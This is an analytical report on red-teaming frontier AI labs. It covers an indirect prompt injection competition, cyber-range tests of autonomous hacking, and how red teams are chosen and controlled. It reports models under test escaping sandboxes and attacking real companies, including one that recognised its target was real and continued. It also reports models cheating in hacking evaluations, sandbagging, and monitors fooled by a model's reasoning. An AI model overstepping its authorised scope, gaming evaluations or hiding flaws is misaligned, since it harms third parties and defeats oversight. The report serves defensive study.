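The security company Gray Swan worked with several frontier labs and the British and American government institutes for AI testing to hold a public competition in indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. Participants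 succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A success rate of 0.5% offers less protection than it appears to, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants were not running out of working attacks.

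The participants had help that most real attackers lack. They could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The models date from 2025, so the rates don't show how newer models would perform.

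The competition is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was less common. A lab that tests its model only with attacks developed against an easier target may therefore overestimate its model's resistance.

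Like other model red-teaming, the competition reveals little about the labs' own defences, but it becomes relevant to them when a lab's staff use the same agents. Some coding scenarios used copies of open-source projects, including software for training language models. If an agent at the imagined lab worked on such code, an outsider's hidden instruction might reach the training system. An exercise should therefore also test which folders the agent can open and whether anyone checks its changes.

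Repeated competitions could show how well a lab learns from attacks. The organisers gave each participating lab the attack data on its own models, and Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If a lab's models improve more between rounds than its rivals' models, the lab is probably using the data well. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty on agents inside the software that customers use, which is a more realistic target than a model in an artificial scenario.

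A red team could test a lab's control over its deployed models by trying to replace one. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve each new model before it is deployed, and regular checks that the running model is the approved one. The control team could give the red team an employee's account and a harmless, marked version of the model. The red team would try to get this version running on a test system that no customer uses. It should also try to change the lab's standing instructions to the model, because this can alter the model's behaviour without changing the checksum of its weights.

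## AI models as attackers and defenders

In 2026, AI models became able to attack a whole simulated company network without human help. A lab can now use them for part of a red team's work at a small fraction of the usual price. But models being tested also broke into the systems of real companies uninvolved in the tests, and one of these attacks went unnoticed for about seven months.

### The Zero Energy range

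The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the internal network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The builders planted no way into this network, so the models had to find their own.

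AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

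Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. But all the runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed against others.

Several conditions limit what a lab can conclude from the test:

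- **No active defenders.** Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody watched for the attack or responded to it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once defenders reacted.
- **No safeguards.** AISI switched off the protections that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. An ordinary customer would not get the same performance.
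- **Extra starting access.** A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.
- **A small network.** The range had no internet access, cloud systems or real users. The models had less to search than in most companies, but also fewer possible ways in.

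The setup error in effect granted access by accident, so the conclusion is conditional, like those in earlier sections. An intruder with a foothold in a network like this one and an unrestricted model of this quality could probably take over the network if nobody responded. AISI plans to test the two stages separately, starting one test outside the network and the other inside. It also calls the present result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than the range could measure.

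AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that, without human help, can either find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many hardened, critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides evidence about the second ability.

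### What becomes cheaper and faster

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. A skilled tester costs about $200 an hour, based on the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for a red team contract. At the median price, a lab could attack a network like Zero Energy on each of 250 working days for $42,000 a year.

The best direct comparison with human labour comes from one difficult task, in which an attacker had to work out what an unfamiliar program does. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Digital Today reported AISI's estimate that a human expert might need about 12 hours, which would cost $2,400 at $200 an hour. The comparison leaves out the cost of the people who set up the task and check the answer, and it is little help in judging tasks that the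 model fails.

Models still fail many tasks, despite recent progress. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement within a few months.

A faster attack shortens only one part of an exercise. Without its red team phase, a European bank test would still take 46 to 48 weeks. A lab would gain more by using cheap AI runs for frequent small tests between full exercises.

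Real attackers get the same savings. A cost of $168 is well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest attacker class. OpenAI gives the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In July, AISI found that leading open models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available to anyone by the middle of 2027. Some open models are also cheap to run. One range test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder, although the cheaper model was less capable.

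### When models under test entered real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August and disclosed it in September.

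All four happened in exercises built by the same partner, Irregular. Anthropic had asked the models to retrieve a secret "flag" from a fictional target.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached customer data | Identified the company as real in its written reasoning and continued |
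| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application after failing to reach its target | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic looked for further cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, and found none of similar or greater severity.

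Over the summer, models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

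Government testers had the same problem. On 4 August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so closing accidental connections would not have prevented this incident.

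### What failed in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had checked that the test machines were cut off from it. Anthropic wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Some targets were unreachable, which gave the models a reason to look elsewhere. Nobody was watching the runs live, and Anthropic had removed the models' usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability.

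Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it partly withdrew that explanation because further experiments showed that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

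In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models did so only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated. Still, a red team could not accept a human tester who attacked the wrong company in even a small share of exercises.

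Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so a lab should start with isolation. But the Hugging Face case shows that a capable model may escape an isolated environment, so the lab also needs other barriers and a model that stays within the limits of its task.

### How Anthropic changed its tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It resumed them with new controls, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. It also built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow rules that cover:

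1. **Isolation.** The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before each test.
2. **A trial escape.** Under close supervision, the partner first asks the model to try to get out and to report if it succeeds. A second sandbox should ideally surround the first.
3. **A solvable task.** The partner confirms that the model can reach the goal without leaving the permitted area.
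4. **Clear limits.** The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of merely stating that there is no connection.
5. **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the limits ends the run if the model crosses them.

These rules resemble the rules of engagement for a human red team, but weekly meetings like those in the bank tests would be far too slow for supervising a model. Mythos 5's package was public for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. A control team supervising such a model would need an automatic stop and someone on duty throughout the run.

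The greater difficulty for a lab is that a full red team exercise normally takes place on live systems, while Anthropic's first rule calls for a sealed environment. A lab could let the model search a replica for weaknesses and have human testers try the promising attacks on the real network. This would keep the model away from outsiders, but the model would miss any fault that the replica does not reproduce. If the lab does use the model on its live network, it should at least block outgoing connections and separate its suppliers' systems from its own.

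AISI also introduced new security measures for its tests, and on 1 October it published an account of them and of the work that remained. AISI had already learned in April that sandboxes can reveal more than their builders expect, when an AI agent inside one identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

### AI on the defending side

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test version of the institute's own research platform. AISI reported that they found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. For a lab, this is in some ways more useful evidence than Zero Energy, because the target was a working organisation's platform and the staff fixed what the models found.

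Suppliers have benefited on a larger scale. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, some decades old. Anthropic then launched Project Glasswing to let technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their products (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes the launch). Labs that install the fixes benefit too.

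Installing security fixes has become a large job. In a speech in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. These figures don't show how many break-ins the fixes prevented.

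After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Any patch can break something, so careful organisations test patches before installing them everywhere, but installing them within hours leaves little time for this.

The conflict is greatest on a training cluster. If the imagined lab installed 30 urgent patches a month and each one stopped the cluster for two hours, the cluster would lose 60 hours, or about 8% of the month. Installing the patches in weekly groups would cut the loss to about eight hours but leave some flaws open for a week. The lab could reduce the conflict by patching its public servers at once and isolating the cluster well enough that its patches can wait for the next planned stop.

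Strengthening a lab's defences can take staff away from product development and model training. From April 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features, because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Researchers also left model training for a time to help. Among other changes, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

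AI can monitor systems as well as repair them. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its models' attacks, and the live monitors reliably did. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A blue team should therefore give its monitors independent evidence, such as network records, rather than rely on the attacker's own account.

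Attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, according to Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, while a defender's agent might shut down a healthy server. Defenders' AI tools may also refuse their requests. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that the growing restrictions on frontier models slow security teams down during real incidents. Bianco works for Cisco, which sells security products, but a lab can check this claim by including its AI tools in an exercise and recording each refusal that delays the blue team.

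Until early November, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the rise in discovered flaws. By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Many of the attackers used software originally designed for red teams. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so a lab still gains a lot from basic repairs.

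### Whether AI can replace a human red team

AI can search software and networks more cheaply and broadly than a human team can. A lab can point a model at every internal service, repeat the search each week and check within hours whether a repair works, while a human team has to choose a few routes to try. Cathedral's use of AI agents against Anthropic suggests that the method also works on a real lab's business systems.

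Twelve of RAND's 38 routes to the weights are in its physical and human categories. A model can help plan these attacks and write convincing messages, but a person has to walk past the guard or judge whether a nervous employee has reached their limit. Zero Energy had no buildings or real users, so it provides no evidence about either kind of route.

AISI's testing also provides no evidence about stealth. A good human red team slows down when defenders become suspicious, or deliberately draws their attention, as CISA's did. AISI would need to add human defenders to learn whether a model can do the same.

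Human testers are also better at recognising when an exercise has gone wrong. Anthropic thought that a human participant would have realised, from the effort Mythos 5 needed to publish its package, that the exercise had become real. A person would probably then have called the control team. For now, it makes sense for models to search widely and continuously, and for people to set the limits, handle physical and human routes of attack, and decide what to attempt on live systems.

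### When a lab's model tests the lab

A frontier lab will naturally want to use its own best model to test its security, because it can run that model without safeguards and without revealing the lab's weaknesses to outsiders. Anthropic has used its models to look for flaws in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. But those sandboxes are partly meant to contain the same models. If a model found a way out and did not report it, the lab would wrongly believe the sandbox was secure, and the model could still use the flaw to escape.

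Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents, but this is a reasonable precaution given how well the sandbagging models in AISI's auditing game hid their abilities. Models' successes need checking too, because AISI found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

A lab also has a commercial interest in its models doing well in tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In September, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so both findings may be correct, but a lab that relied only on its own tests would have missed the problem.

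One check is to plant known flaws in the replica and count how many the model reports. If it reports eight out of ten, it probably misses about a fifth of similar real flaws. This would reveal a careless tester, but a deceptive model could report all ten planted flaws and withhold a serious real one.

A second model from another developer would be less likely to share the first one's faults. But using that model through a rival's service would mean sending the rival a description of the lab's weaknesses. The lab could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model might be several months behind. Human testers could then concentrate on the sandbox and on cases where the two models disagree.

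## Who should be allowed to act as red team

A successful red team finishes an exercise knowing how to steal a lab's model weights or tamper with its training. The lab therefore needs a team that will report everything it finds to the lab and keep it secret from everyone else. Four tests help to decide whether a candidate is suitable.

- **Skill.** Can the team imitate the attacker that the lab is worried about, and does it understand both networks and AI models?
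- **Trustworthiness.** Will its members keep secrets and stay within the rules?
- **Independence.** Does the team gain or lose anything if the result is good or bad?
- **Accountability.** Can somebody outside the team check its work and penalise it for carelessness or dishonesty?

A candidate for the red team may meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a former intelligence officer may be highly skilled and never reveal a secret, but still have a conflict of interest because they own shares in the lab.

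### Six candidates

| Candidate | Skill | Trustworthiness | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff | Know the systems best | Already hold many of the secrets | Low | To the lab's managers |
| Commercial security firms | Strong on networks, often weaker on AI | Rests on contracts and reputation | Limited, because the lab pays | Through contracts and lost business |
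| Intelligence agencies | Closest to the strongest attackers | Vetted staff, used to secrecy | No commercial interest, but interests of their own | Mostly out of public view |
| Government AI institutes | Strong on models and AI hacking | Public servants with some access to secrets | Need the labs' cooperation | To ministers, and partly to the public |
| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on models, very few people | Rests on reputation | No profit motive, but need continued access | To funders |
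| Individuals and the public | Varied and hard to predict | Unknown without screening | Often high | Weak |

A lab's own staff can test its defences every week without a new contract. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers see more of their systems than outsiders do, but that speed and commercial pressure can leave them with blind spots. The paper is about testing models, but a lab's network engineers work under the same pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, has criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts that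 outside assessors can add expertise and independent methods, but only "where appropriate".

Commercial security firms have long experience of breaking into ordinary companies to test their defenses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes this conventional testing as mature and says that some leading labs already pay for it. It describes outside testing of the protections for model weights, and of weaknesses specific to machine learning, as far less developed. A lab could therefore hire a respected firm and still leave its most unusual systems almost untested.

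Intelligence agencies can base red team exercises on what they know about real attackers. *AI Security Priorities* argues that government red teams with such intelligence can provide better assessments than commercial ones. This advantage matters most for OC5 exercises.

Government AI institutes have grown quickly. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has much less. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 and has since built demanding cyber ranges. But testing a model is different from breaking into the company that made it. AISI's agents also took unauthorised action against real organisations in 2026, so a government institute needs the same controls as any other red team.

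Non-profit evaluators have few staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR, which measures what AI models can do, had 21 to 50 staff, and that Apollo Research, which studies deception by models, had 15 to 20. They estimated that the whole field of dedicated safety evaluators, including the government institutes, had a few hundred people. Small teams can still be useful inside a lab. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with deep access and found gaps.

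Members of the public bring numbers and variety to a red team. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. In September and October 2024, its 457 participants tried to make three language models misbehave, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organisers then chose the red team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. An open contest like this can find talented people before they get access to anything sensitive, but it doesn't test whether they would keep a lab's secrets, and skill at manipulating a language model is poor evidence of skill at breaking into a data centre.

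### Four published answers

Miyazono would confine red-teaming to a few respected organisations, and suggests eight, including the NSA's AI Security Center, Microsoft's threat intelligence team and the security companies Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Trail of Bits. These teams would also recruit people with unusual backgrounds, such as anonymous hobbyists who are good at getting round models' safeguards, and participants in the AI events at DEF CON. The recruits would contribute methods that permanent staff might not think of, and the organisation would keep the work disciplined. The pilot would give each task to two teams.

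Several names on the list would not be independent enough to test particular labs. Google, which builds frontier models, owns Mandiant. Microsoft builds its own models and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Either team might do excellent work at a bank, but a rival lab that hired one would show a competitor where its secrets are. An approved list would therefore need to say which labs each team may test.

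Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies supply the infrastructure teams and that specialist companies, such as Gray Swan, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits, supply the model teams. Of these companies, only Trail of Bits is also on Miyazono's list of possible red teams, and Miyazono lists Palisade as a possible blue team. Even people who want a short list do not yet agree on which companies should be on it or which side each should play.

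Dividing the work this way could hide a serious weakness. At the imagined lab, an intelligence team might obtain an account that can edit one folder of training data and report this as a minor success. A model specialist might know that the folder feeds the last stage of training, where a few hundred altered examples could plant a backdoor. The lab could reduce this risk by having both teams plan the attack together and having the intelligence team give the model team the access it actually gained. If the attack only involves publishing poisoned text for the lab to collect, the model team can work alone, since it doesn't need to break into anything.

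*AI Security Priorities* calls for criteria to select and approve elite teams in advance, without naming any. It also calls for incentives that reward thorough searching and measures to ensure that successive exercises use different attack strategies. This is the most flexible of the proposals, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is what the criteria should be.

Other researchers advocate public red-teaming. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They ask whose interests red-teaming protects and who gets to define a problem. They object that the public is usually invited only to test finished systems and has no say while companies are building them. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would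 choose.

Both works are about harmful answers from models, where an ordinary user may notice something an expert would miss. Their case for mass participation doesn't apply to attacks on a lab's network, because most people have no relevant experience and each extra participant could leak information. Their question about interests still applies, because a closed group of lab executives and security officials might concentrate on theft, which costs the lab money and worries the government, and neglect tampering that would mainly harm customers. People outside the group could help choose the objectives and read a summary of the results without learning how to reach the weights.

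### The case for a short approved list

The argument for admitting only a few teams has three premises:

1. A red team's findings are dangerous, because a report that helps a lab close a route also helps an attacker use it.
2. Vetting the testers makes leaks less likely.
3. Few teams are skilled enough to imitate the attackers that labs fear most.

If all this is true, labs should probably use only a few pre-approved red teams.

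Red team findings can be dangerous, but some are more dangerous than others. A complete route to the weights is dangerous until the lab has closed it, and perhaps afterwards if other labs have the same weakness. A fault on the public website is less sensitive because anyone might find it. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of government-led exercises and sharing anonymised lessons among the participating companies. The lab would then need either staff cleared to read the full report or a version detailed enough for its engineers to make the repairs.

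Intelligence agencies can also have a conflict of interest as red teams, because the flaws they find are valuable to states. Suppose an agency's red team finds a zero-day in software that both the imagined lab and a foreign ministry use. If the agency tells the software's maker, the lab becomes safer, but the agency may lose a way to spy on the ministry. The American government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it for its own operations. Keeping a flaw secret is risky because tools that exploit it can leak. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a leaked hacking tool that experts widely attribute to the NSA.

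A lab that invites a government agency to act as red team should obtain a written promise that the agency will report every flaw it finds. The lab can look for omissions by comparing the report with its own logs or by asking a commercial team to test the same systems, but neither method is certain to reveal them. Customers in other countries may object even if the agency behaves perfectly, because they cannot check what it took away.

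Vetting can lower the risk of leaks, but limiting the number of people who know may lower it more. If each person who reads a full report has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among 100 readers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If vetting cut each reader's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one leak would fall to about 18%. With only ten unvetted readers, it would be under 10%. A lab can do both, but it shouldn't treat vetting as a reason to circulate the report widely.

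Vetting also does not make a team independent. It tests whether people will keep the lab's secrets, but a team that keeps them may still play down bad news to keep a client. One developer wrote in its safety framework that it might give "vetted and qualified external red teams" an unredacted version, but did not say whether the teams would be independent. Partly for that reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework only 10% for involving outside auditors.

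A short list could make this kind of capture better or worse. A lab that can choose among 50 teams can look for a lenient one. With only three, it has less choice, but those teams may become comfortable with a handful of regular clients. The risk also depends heavily on who matches teams to labs. Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. An outside body that assigned the teams could prevent labs from shopping for a lenient team, whether the list was long or short.

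The evidence that skilled red teams are scarce is strongest at the top of the OC scale. It is much weaker for OC3 exercises, which commercial firms already offer and most labs probably need first. A closed list of approved teams could also prolong the shortage, because new teams can't gain experience if labs may hire only experienced ones.

Using the same few teams everywhere also creates shared blind spots. Suppose the imagined lab has 20 serious flaws and any one team would find half of them. Two teams that work in unrelated ways would find about 15 between them, but two with the same training and tools might find the same ten, and the lab could mistake their agreement for proof that they had found everything. Brundage and colleagues favour a broad pool of qualified auditors partly for this reason. Miyazono's unconventional recruits would help if the permanent staff let them try their own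 methods.

Together, the premises justify a short list of approved teams for exercises that come close to the weights or the training process, but not for all exercises. Outsiders could test public products under bounty rules, and screened individuals could attack replicas that contain no secrets. Teams that did well in these tests could apply for approval to work on live systems. The criteria would be public so that newcomers could qualify, and approval would expire so that careless teams could lose their place.

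### When red-teamers help write the rules

*AI Security Priorities* is an example of the conflict of interest that such criteria would have to address. Two of its three authors from Irregular co-founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the priorities. Besides red-team specifications, the paper recommends protocols for auditing labs, security standards and public-private partnerships, all of which could bring Irregular business.

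The paper discloses all of this, and RAND's reviewers received the disclosure before they began. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and RAND also asked them to check the design of the interviews, workshop and scoring. This is a serious check, but even reviewers who can spot a leading question can't know what the experts would have said in a workshop that somebody else had designed. RAND also employs several of the paper's other authors, so the review was not wholly external.

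None of this shows that the recommendations are wrong, but it matters more for the approval criteria than for the paper's other proposals, because a small change of wording could decide which companies get the work. For example, a reasonable-sounding rule that an approved team must already have tested two frontier labs would admit Irregular, which has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and shut out most newcomers.

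Excluding such companies from the discussion would be a mistake too, since they know things that nobody else does. Irregular's misunderstanding with Anthropic about internet access, for instance, gave both companies first-hand knowledge of how a test can reach real victims. Red-team companies could give evidence on draft criteria, while people with no commercial interest make the decisions. Such people are hard to find in a field of a few hundred specialists. For example, one of Irregular's founders contributed to the RUSI work on secure access, which Google supported, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI.

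*AI Security Priorities* itself proposes remedies for auditors that would suit red teams equally well:

- **Rotation.** A lab changes its testers after a set number of exercises, so that they don't become too friendly with the defenders or too used to the same routes. Each new team needs time to learn the systems. With only three approved teams, the first would soon be back, and it would know that.
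- **Separating audit from advice.** A company that designs a lab's defences does not also test them. American law has restricted consulting by financial auditors for their audit clients since 2002.
- **Outside quality review.** Another qualified team examines the plan, the logs and the report, and asks why the testers abandoned certain routes. Government officials could also make spot checks.

Separating audit from advice would affect purple teaming. If a team that helped improve the lab's monitoring returned the next year to test it, the team would be assessing its own work. The lab could keep the original team for the purple phase and hire another for the next secret attack.

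Brundage and colleagues also propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the lab and wait for a set period before moving between a lab and an auditor. Because so many AI experts have worked for a frontier lab or own shares in one, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under somebody else's lead. That is a reasonable compromise for a red team, which benefits from knowing how a lab works, as long as the report states their connection to the lab.

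Under a fee limit, no auditor would depend on one client for too much of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A company that tested only frontier labs, and earned the same from each, would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. There may not be enough frontier labs for that. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or that auditors do more work outside frontier AI. Most large security firms already have many other clients, so the limit would be hardest on small firms that specialize in attacking AI models, and labs particularly need those firms.

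Even a team paid the same fee whatever it finds will hope for another contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Testers would then depend less on any one lab, but they would still depend on the labs as a group, so somebody other than the labs should decide how to spend the fund. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who want accurate estimates of risk. But insurers care about the losses they cover, and much of the damage from a stolen model might fall on people with no policy. There is little evidence on which system works best, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one.

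Testers also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the one that has overseen auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It could certify teams, inspect their work and withdraw approval. Avin, Belfield and colleagues wrote in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) that auditing can build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. The body would need to see enough of a red team's secret report to judge it, so its inspectors would need vetting too.

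### Giving outsiders access safely

A lab that brings in outside testers takes on a new risk, because attackers can target the testers. Hurel and colleagues, who studied this problem in three workshops and consulted 39 experts, distinguish three levels of access to a model.

| Level | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black box | Send requests and read the answers, with basic documents |
| Grey box | Also see some internal data, retrain the model on chosen examples and read more detailed documents |
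| White box | Examine the weights, design, training data and full records of development |

How much access a red team should have depends on its objective. A team trying to steal a dummy weights file doesn't need white-box access to the real model, and granting it would create a risk for no benefit. A team looking for a hidden loyalty may need full white-box access, since Lamerton and Roger's testers usually failed when they could only converse with the model.

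The experts rated the ability to change a model's internal workings as the riskiest kind of access, and the ability to send it requests as one of the least risky. They judged that stolen passwords and access that outlasts the test make every kind more dangerous. These ratings are judgements, not measured rates of harm, and Hurel and colleagues want to check them against data from real evaluations. The ratings cover commercial evaluators and independent researchers, but not government agencies.

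The recommended controls fit a red team with a few changes. The lab screens the testers, checks their company's security, gives them only the access that the task requires and records what they do. The contract sets how quickly each side must report a breach and when the testers must destroy the data they hold. Brundage and colleagues add that a lab can show its most sensitive information to only part of the team, on the lab's premises.

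The control team should keep the log of the testers' sessions where the blue team can't read it, because the log would reveal a secret exercise. The lab also shouldn't restrict the red team so tightly in the name of safety that it stops resembling an attacker. A better precaution is to have the team work and keep its notes on machines the lab supplies, so that a thief who breaks into the testers' office won't find the notes there.

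Some evaluators may soon receive far more access than labs now choose to give. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft EU rules under which official evaluators could get access to the model weights, the computers that host them and anything else that a company's employees can access. An evaluator with that access would be as valuable a target for spies as a senior engineer.

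Ending a red team's access is as important as granting it. The imagined lab has already left a former data-centre contractor with a working account, and it could easily do the same with a red team. Hurel and colleagues recommend making login details expire automatically and searching for forgotten evaluation accounts. A week after the exercise, the control team could ask the testers to try their old accounts, none of which should work.

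## What makes an attack on a lab authorised

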